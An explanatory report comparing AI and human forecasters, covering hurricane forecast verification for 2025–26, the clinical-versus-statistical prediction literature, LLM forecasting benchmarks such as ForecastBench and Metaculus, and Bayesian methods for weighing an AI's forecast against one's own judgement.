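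The Center began using AI models in late June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's to some of its blends in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The official forecast therefore already combines human judgement and model output. When it is less accurate than DeepMind's, forecasters have done worse than the model even with access to its output and much else, so the result does not show what unaided humans can do.

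### The 2025 season

The Center publishes a yearly comparison of its forecasts with the models', scored on the same cases. The one for 2025, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, gives these average track errors in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km):

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: HCCA |
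|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" fits the 4% difference at 12 hours, but from 24 to 72 hours DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller. That gap is larger than the official forecast's 5–9% improvement on its own average for the previous five years. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were 6–27% smaller from 48 to 120 hours, even though the official forecasts set accuracy records that season.

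Forecasters improved on HCCA at 48, 72 and 96 hours in both regions. Part of that improvement may have come from DeepMind's forecasts, which they could see but the Center's blends did not yet include. In hindsight, they would have made better track forecasts by copying DeepMind most of the time. But during the season they had only test results and a few months of live forecasts to judge it by, and forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive in time.

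One season is also a small sample. The Atlantic comparison covers 170 forecasts at 24 hours and 59 at five days, from about eleven storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. It also includes a dozen models and blends, so the one that ranks first will owe its place partly to luck. If luck were the main reason for DeepMind's lead, that lead should have shrunk or disappeared in 2026.

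Forecasters did better on intensity, the speed of the storm's strongest winds. In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat DeepMind at 12 hours, with an average error of 6.1 knots against 7.1. After that the two were close, with DeepMind 4–6% better from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast beat DeepMind by 7–21% at every lead time, although a regional physics-based model beat both at four and five days.

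Dan Brown, who runs forecasting operations at the Center, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Knowing the storm's current state better should help most in the first hours, which fits the Atlantic result at 12 hours. It explains the eastern Pacific result less convincingly, because the official forecast's biggest advantage over DeepMind there came at 60 hours.

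The hardest part of forecasting intensity is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. For 2023–25, Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models did and had a higher threat score. But the score covered only storms that did intensify rapidly, so false alarms in other storms didn't count. A second comparison covered every case where rapid intensification was either forecast or under way. In the Atlantic, official forecasts had the smallest errors at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best up to 36 hours, but some blends and regional models had smaller errors at longer lead times. Both comparisons mostly cover the period before the Center used AI models, so they show that forecasters improved on older guidance.

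Forecasters also issue their own estimates, to the nearest 10%, of the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven days. In 2025 the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated in both regions, but many of the seven-day probabilities were too low. In the eastern Pacific, storms formed more often than forecast at most probabilities between 10% and 80%. The three-year record shows the same bias. Adjusting the probabilities to match past frequencies could remove much of it.

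### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind's lead on track grew in 2026, and luck is now a poor explanation for it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind beat every other publicly available model in the comparison, and its track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's preliminary figures to mid-October, which still had DeepMind ahead of the official track in both oceans.

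DeepMind and the official forecast predicted intensity about equally well in early September, and HCCA did better than both. Because HCCA is automated, this weakens the argument that forecasters are still needed for their skill with intensity. It also resembles the result from 2012, when forecasters improved on most single models but not on the best corrected blend.

These figures are provisional. The Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so the next full comparison will probably not appear before spring 2027. Most of the evidence will come from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), compared with 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific (WSB Radio, *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014*, 2026).

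Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez, who supply some of these figures, are also co-authors of DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the model, according to the reference list in *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts. That doesn't make the error figures wrong, and Cangialosi and Martinez were reporting that their own agency's forecast was less accurate, but a test by outsiders is still useful.

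Researchers at the University at Albany published a study in November 2026 covering 385 cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that they found DeepMind's model about as accurate as human forecasters beyond one day, with fewer false alarms of rapid intensification than existing tools. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes two consistent faults in the model. It predicted winds that were too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times, and its range of outcomes was too narrow, so the actual winds fell outside it more often than they should have. The researchers tested an older version, and newer ones may differ.

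Brian Tang, who led the study, argues that forecasters can allow for the low bias if they know about it. That is true, but software is also good at correcting errors that repeat. ECMWF's single-run AI model had an even worse low bias on hurricane winds. In August the centre introduced a simple correction, which Lowry reports cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction does not yet cover the AI ensemble.

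Other evidence suggests that the gains from AI are not limited to one model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The two operational ensembles improved on ECMWF's physics ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe.

### Hurricane Isaias

Forecasters faced a choice between conflicting models before Hurricane Isaias made landfall in October 2026. Several days ahead, physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm heading towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

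HurriLab, a company that Wallace Hogsett founded after years as the Center's science officer, compared the ensembles afterwards. The US and European physics ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service did much better. DeepMind's was the closest, and three days ahead it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. But Michael Brennan, the Center's director, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the official blended forecast predicted the storm's intensity better than DeepMind's did.

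When models split into two groups like this, a simple average puts landfall between them, which may be less likely than either, so someone has to decide whether to average the groups or choose one. DeepMind's record by October and the agreement of the other AI models gave forecasters good reason to favour the eastern group, though models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. An automated blend that weights models by their recent errors would also have favoured the eastern group.

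Isaias is only one storm, and it became a famous example because the AI models got it right. Brown suggests they may have done so because they seem good at picking up quick shifts in the winds that steer a storm. If that holds over many storms, forecasters could give the AI models more weight when the steering winds are complicated.

### Accuracy against consistency

Forecasters often defend their changes to the track for reasons other than accuracy. Models run again every six or twelve hours, and Brown says a single model can "wildly flip" between runs. The Center's forecasters prefer to move the official track gradually until later runs confirm that a shift is real. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because officials find it hard to plan a large evacuation around a forecast that keeps jumping.

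Forecasters can adjust gradually without losing accuracy. Suppose the latest run shifts a storm's track 60 miles towards a town, and in past runs half of such shifts lasted and half reversed completely. The best single estimate is then a shift of 30 miles. A forecaster who moves the track that far will be steadier than the model and, judged by squared error, more accurate.

If nine in ten such shifts last, the best estimate is a shift of 54 miles. A forecaster who still moves the track only 30 miles leaves it 24 miles short on average, and can already expect to move it further the same way at the next update. People in the town learn about part of the danger six hours late, which matters if they need those hours to leave. Whether gradual changes help therefore depends on how often the model's shifts last.

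Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much four- and five-day forecasts changed between updates in 2023–25. In the Atlantic, the official forecast changed less than the US, European and British models and two leading blends, and it was at least as accurate as all of them. Consistency therefore does not seem to have made it less accurate than these models. But the comparison leaves out DeepMind, the only model for which the trade-off between consistency and accuracy now matters.

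Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, suggests that the trade-off can be real. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, Lowry reports, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. The track also shifted well to the east in the last three days, suddenly putting the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit. A slow adjustment would have meant a later warning for people there.

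Consistency probably doesn't explain most of DeepMind's lead, though. No forecaster limits the jumps in HCCA's forecasts, yet in 2025 HCCA was less accurate than the official forecast at 48 to 96 hours. If caution about jumps greatly reduced accuracy, the official forecast should have trailed HCCA as well, unless the forecasters' other changes made up for the loss. A simpler explanation is that forecasters gave DeepMind less weight than its accuracy turned out to justify, which is understandable for a new model.

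Consistency doesn't necessarily require a person either. A computer could smooth DeepMind's track by moving the previous forecast only halfway towards each new run. Comparing the official forecast with this smoothed track, on both accuracy and steadiness, would test the forecasters' defence much better than comparing it with the raw model. If the smoothed track were both more accurate and steadier, consistency would no longer be a reason to adjust the model's track by hand. Forecasters might still beat a fixed rule by recognising which jumps are real, for example when an aircraft has just found the storm's centre in a new place.

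Showing the uncertainty also makes small jumps less harmful. The Center surrounds its track with a cone made of circles, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast's errors over the past five years. In 2026, the circle for Atlantic forecasts three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles. Someone who plans for the whole cone therefore has little reason to change plans when the central line shifts by 30 miles.

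### Does the official forecast beat every model?

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, who then worked at the National Hurricane Center, urged the public to focus on the official forecast. He said verification showed it was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The Center's March 2026 report refers readers to this interview.

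The report's figures for Atlantic tracks in 2023–25 support the claim, but they don't include DeepMind. ECMWF's model, the best individual model over those three years, had about 5% less skill than the official forecast at most lead times. In 2025, DeepMind had smaller track errors than the official forecast at every lead time up to 96 hours in the Atlantic, and at every lead time from 36 hours onward in the eastern Pacific. The claim was therefore wrong for tracks that season, and the preliminary figures for 2026 contradict it more strongly. It wasn't strictly true of intensity either, since DeepMind did slightly better than the official forecast at some Atlantic lead times.

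In 2025, no single model beat the official forecast on both track and intensity in both regions. That matters to someone who must choose one source before the season starts, without knowing which model will do best. It does not show that forecasters should keep adjusting DeepMind's track forecasts as much as they did that year.

The difference matters less to people on the coast than the percentages suggest. In three-day Atlantic forecasts, DeepMind's average advantage in 2025 was 15 nautical miles, and few households would prepare differently because of it. Households also need to know about storm surge and when to expect dangerous winds. The Center issues warnings of both about 36 hours ahead, and their accuracy depends only partly on the track forecast.

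## Do expert forecasters still beat automated methods on politics, economics and other human affairs?

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas before weather forecasters had computer models. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the same facts to make predictions about a patient, a student or a prisoner seeking parole. A clinical prediction is an expert's overall judgement after reading the file, while a statistical prediction comes from a formula or table based on past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the expert.

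A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons between experts and formulas in predicting health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in nearly half of them, and the two were about equal in nearly as many. The experts were clearly more accurate in only eight. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and the experts' experience made little difference. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice in practice because it costs almost nothing to run.

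### Why simple formulas did so well

The formulas were often crude. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, and statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that these models can predict well even without carefully chosen weights. In one of its examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students in Illinois from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. A formula that gave every fact equal weight reached 0.60. Even random weights reached 0.51, as long as each had the right sign, positive or negative.

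Rough weights work because useful facts tend to overlap. A student with high test scores usually has good earlier grades too, so shifting weight from one to the other changes the ranking very little. People often do worse than rough weights because they give too much weight to vivid details, such as a good interview, and too little to dull ones.

They are also inconsistent, and may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday. Suppose an expert's judgements have a consistent part with variance V, which correlates r with the outcome, and random noise with variance N. The correlation of the judgements with the outcome is then

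r × √(V / (V + N))

If r is 0.5 and the noise varies as much as the consistent part, the expert achieves only 0.35. A formula gives the same answer for the same file every time, so its N is zero. This explains why, in a study Lewis Goldberg published in 1970, most of the formulas he fitted to individual clinicians' diagnoses then diagnosed patients better than the clinicians they copied.

Experts still had to decide which facts belonged in the formula. Meehl also allowed for an expert who knows a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

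### Political experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgement, collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but still did worse than the statistical models.

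Tetlock then found people who could do much better. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which had thousands of volunteers and called about the top 2% of them "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

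Subject knowledge does not seem to give specialists an advantage over superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about risks such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. An automated method that matches superforecasters has therefore matched a stronger group than the pundits in Tetlock's first study.

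### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

A formula of Meehl's kind needs data on many similar cases, which don't exist for a question like whether two particular governments will sign a treaty by June. Large language models, the AI behind chatbots, can attempt such a question because they read news and documents as a human forecaster would. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The system can do a week of human research in half an hour, which leaves less need for hunches. But it can also be overconfident or misapply probability.

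Unlike a formula, a language model can give different answers to the same question. Developers reduce this noise by averaging several attempts. The AI company xAI took eight forecasts per question. Averaging them would cut the variance from independent errors to an eighth but leave any error that all eight share.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasters only on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. It has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from public records, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and usually concern single events. For these, forecasters can see the market's price, or the website's combined forecast, from about ten days before their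 forecasts are due.

The people and the newest AI systems have answered different questions, and one set may have been easier. The researchers therefore adjust each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If the market price implies a 70% chance, a forecaster predicts 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the researchers estimate their difficulty from other forecasters' results.

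### From a human lead to rough parity

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 forecasting questions. Their median forecast was more accurate than the best of 17 language models, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The models were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the general public.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, estimates that superforecasters' lead over AI had narrowed to 0.017 Brier points by January 2026, or about a year of AI progress. Its trend line reaches parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In April, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Those scores are on a converted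 scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50.

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The company Cassi had the leading system, followed by xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

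"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". One-sided tests against equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind entries. Large p-values can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that there are too few questions to tell them apart. Data on the superforecasters is limited, since only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August, and those 57 counted for half of their overall score.

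### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, objected within days. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the original tournament showed that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its facts about the baseline are right. The Institute also warned that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

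The format also helped the humans. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare one model with a group's median, since a median removes much of each person's noise. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

Because the baseline is frozen, the claim applies only to superforecasters as they worked in that exercise. It does not show how a team in 2026 would do with time to argue and AI tools for research. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results were public in early December.

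### How much comes from the market price?

A system that sees a market price can score well by repeating it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its prompts. Cassi's January system made its own forecast first, then had a language model review any forecast that differed much from the market price. The review improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

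Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what the price is worth. On the 100-point scale in August, the results for market questions were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeated the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' score is lower than in April, although none of their forecasts changed. The scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

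The basic models would have done better by repeating the price they were shown. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than that price, and that none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. But the calculation used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the one in the prompt, so the test was harder than this description suggests. In a rougher comparison with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries still failed to beat it.

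Copying the market price can't alone explain Cassi's result, because Cassi scored better than even the fresher price would have. The same is true of the superforecasters, who could also see the price. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and theirs was −0.0173. The difference of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score, whose 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. On these questions, the best people and the best machine each seem to add a little information beyond the market price.

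Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which superforecasters beat the market on US interest-rate decisions, while an AI system only matched it. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance when the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the cut happens, and the test, which began in November 2024, covers little more than a dozen meetings.

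Trading profits suggest the opposite. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is hard to do by copying prices. But successful traders are more likely to make the news, and a bot can profit by searching thousands of contracts for the few with bad prices, without beating the market on a typical question.

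### Metaculus's professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids two of these problems. It collects new human forecasts each season and hides them from the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions on topics such as Tesla deliveries and petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. They competed against the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

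For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability from the human team. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, relative to the professionals' |
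|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals have won every time, but their last two wins could easily be due to chance. For spring 2026, the 95% interval for the score difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a human lead as large as in 2025 but allows a modest one. The professionals gave the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots made up the difference by winning some of the other questions by larger margins. In the summer, the four best people still outscored every bot.

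AI forecasters match professionals only if someone has picked out the good ones, as Metaculus did using separate questions. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, about as far behind the professionals as the best ten had been in 2024.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, forecasters on the site had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because it has only about fifty questions and the best human forecasters may not enter.

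Nobody knows yet whether AI will now overtake expert forecasters. Alexander cites a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is chance. The small change between spring and summer is consistent with that view, but also with steady progress, since a comparison of two seasons with about a hundred questions each could easily miss a gain of a few points.

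### What parity means for your own question

Suppose a fruit grower sells most of the crop abroad and asks an AI forecaster whether the buyer's country will raise its tariff on apples by March. This resembles the questions in the tests because it has a clear answer and a near deadline, and most of the evidence is public. If the system has a record like those of the leading entries, the grower has little reason to expect a more accurate forecast from a panel of superforecasters, which can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander got a forecast from one AI company in five minutes for $8.

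The grower should first check whether a prediction market already covers the question. An active market's price is free and hard to beat, and a system that mostly repeats it adds little. If there is no market, scores on ForecastBench's market questions are a less reliable guide, because the systems had the market price when they made those forecasts. The basic models' score fell to 51.5 without a price, which shows how large the effect can be, although those models also lacked the leading systems' search tools.

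The system that reached parity was a specialised one, not an ordinary chatbot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind specialised ones.

Suppose the grower asks whether the buyer will cancel the contract. The best evidence may be a strained phone call last week or a string of late payments, and the AI has this evidence only if the grower mentions it. No benchmark includes questions that depend on such private facts, so matching superforecasters on benchmarks is no reason to think the AI will predict this better than the grower.

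A grower making a decision might ask a conditional question, such as "If I sign with a second buyer, will the first one cancel?" In tests about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and experts there still think superforecasters are better. Even a correct forecast may not tell the grower what to do, because it can reflect more than the effect of signing. Growers may sign with a second buyer because the first is already in trouble, so cancellations could follow second contracts without being caused by them.

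Long-range forecasts are harder to judge because almost nobody has a track record of making them. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, since all three may have drawn on the same sources and base rates. A grower deciding whether to plant trees that will bear fruit for twenty years has the same difficulty judging long-range forecasts.

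Human and AI forecasters can be equally accurate on average and still make the same mistakes on questions where the recent past is a poor guide. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One low forecast proves little, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* presents it as part of a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress every year.

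## How much weight should an imperfect prediction get beside your own judgement?

Suppose the grower sees a 30% chance that the overseas buyer will cancel this year's contract, partly because of last week's strained phone call. An AI forecaster gives 60%. Buyers have cancelled about 10% of such contracts. The right estimate could be 60% or even 85%, depending on how much of the grower's evidence the AI already had, though many people would settle on a figure between the two forecasts, perhaps 45%.

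### Combining two probabilities

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. You multiply the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

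The grower's 30% means odds of 3 to 7. To get there from 1 to 9, the grower's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 3.86. The AI's 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so its evidence must have multiplied the base-rate odds by 13.5. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both multipliers apply:

(1/9) × 3.86 × 13.5 = 5.79

Odds of 5.79 to 1 are a probability of 85%. This is higher than either forecast because the grower and the AI have each found separate reasons to think that a cancellation is more likely than usual. The same calculation works for any pair of forecasts:

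combined odds = (your odds × the AI's odds) / base-rate odds

The combined probability depends heavily on the base rate. If buyers usually cancelled half of such contracts, the grower's 30% would be evidence against a cancellation, and the combined probability would be only 39%.

Independence here means that, once you know whether the buyer cancelled, knowing the grower's evidence doesn't help you predict the AI's. That might be roughly true if the grower relied on the phone call and the AI on the buyer's published accounts. If both relied on the same news report about the buyer's debts, the formula would count the report twice.

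Now suppose the AI had everything the grower knew, including the phone call, and used it properly. Its 60% already includes the grower's evidence, so the grower should leave it at 60%. In a case between the two, suppose the grower has two independent and equally strong reasons, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.96, and the AI knew only one of them. The grower should then multiply the AI's odds by 1.96 for the other reason, which gives 1.5 × 1.96, or about 2.9, a probability of 75%.

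In a medical example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI only summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing to the doctor's.

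The formula also assumes that both probabilities are well calibrated, so a badly calibrated person or tool will distort the answer. Past results can help with this. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method that learns a person's typical mistakes from their past answers before combining their predictions with a model's. But the method still assumes that the person's predictions are independent of the model's.

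That assumption becomes less safe as more people use the same tools. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many forecasters consult privately. If the grower's export agent also expects a cancellation but formed that view after asking the same AI, the agent's agreement partly repeats the AI's forecast.

### Weighing two numerical estimates

For a quantity such as tonight's lowest temperature, the best combination depends on how large each source's errors are and how closely they are related. Let σ_H be the standard deviation of the person's errors, σ_A that of the AI's, and ρ the correlation between them. Assume that neither source is too high or too low on average. If the AI gets weight w and the person gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

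w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the AI:

w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

Suppose the grower's estimates are typically wrong by 2°C and the AI's by 1°C:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the grower | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.89°C | 1.12°C |
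| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.97°C | 1.22°C |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00°C | 1.32°C |
| 0.75 | −25% | 0.94°C | 1.41°C |

The grower's estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation is below σ_A/σ_H, which is 0.5 here. Above that, the weight becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.75, if the grower estimates 3°C and the AI estimates 1°C, the formula gives 0.5°C, which is below both estimates. This is because when the grower's estimate is well above the AI's, the grower has probably made a large error upwards, and the AI has probably made a smaller one in the same direction. Acting on this without a long record would be unwise, because the result is reliable only if the correlation is known accurately.

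The simple average does worse than the AI alone in every row. Even with independent errors, averaging beats the AI only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's. When the person and the AI have equal typical errors, the best weight for each is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors. Averaging then cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are independent and by 13% if their correlation is 0.5.

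The exact weight matters less than avoiding a very bad one. If the grower's and the AI's errors are independent, putting any weight between 0 and 40% on the grower's judgement is more accurate than using the AI alone, but even the best weight reduces the error by only 11%. Someone much less accurate than the tool therefore loses little by relying on it alone.

To estimate the correlation, the grower needs a diary of both estimates and the temperature that followed. The grower should write down their own estimate before looking at the AI's, because otherwise the AI's number will influence theirs and inflate the correlation.

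### When people count the same evidence twice

Correlated errors can come from shared evidence. Suppose the AI averages 40 temperature readings and the grower averages 10, all equally reliable. The grower's typical error is then twice the AI's. If they share no readings, their errors are independent and the grower's estimate should get 20% of the weight, because it uses 10 of the 50 readings. If the AI's 40 readings include all 10 of the grower's, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the grower's estimate adds nothing.

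Amin and colleagues build their theory on this picture. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the case where the AI has all ten of the grower's readings, it is 10/40, or 0.25. They then split the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

gain from the AI = value of its new information − cost of using it badly

Someone who combines the sources perfectly never does worse with the AI than without it, and never does worse than the AI alone. But Amin and colleagues study someone who knows how accurate each source is and treats the two as independent even when they aren't, a habit that experiments have found in many people. This person makes the same mistake as someone who concludes 85% in the contract example when the AI's prediction already took the phone call into account.

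Their formula measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be their sum. The expected squared error of the person with the AI is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Setting τ_0 and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to 0.67 gives these errors:

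| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | Person alone |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | Person with AI |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | AI alone |

In the top row, the AI has some new information, but the person does worse with the AI than without it, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. The middle row shows complementarity, where the person with the AI does better than either alone. The bottom row shows augmentation, where the AI helps the person, but letting the AI decide alone would work better still.

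The boundaries depend on the overlap. When less than half of the AI's cues are already known to the person, even a weak AI helps. When more than half are, the AI helps only if

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H)

In the example, the person with the AI is the best choice when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10, and the AI alone is best above 1.10. If the overlap were above 0.75, the person with the AI would never be the best choice, whatever the AI's precision. With an overlap of 0.45, the person with the AI would remain the best choice until the AI's precision reached 1.55.

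A better AI may overlap just as much with what its user already knows. If a new model draws more cues from the same pool of data, the cues its user lacks and the cues its user already has increase in roughly the same proportion. The overlap changes when the AI gets a different kind of evidence, such as readings from a sensor in the orchard, or when people start looking at different things. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss, so that more of the output is new to users.

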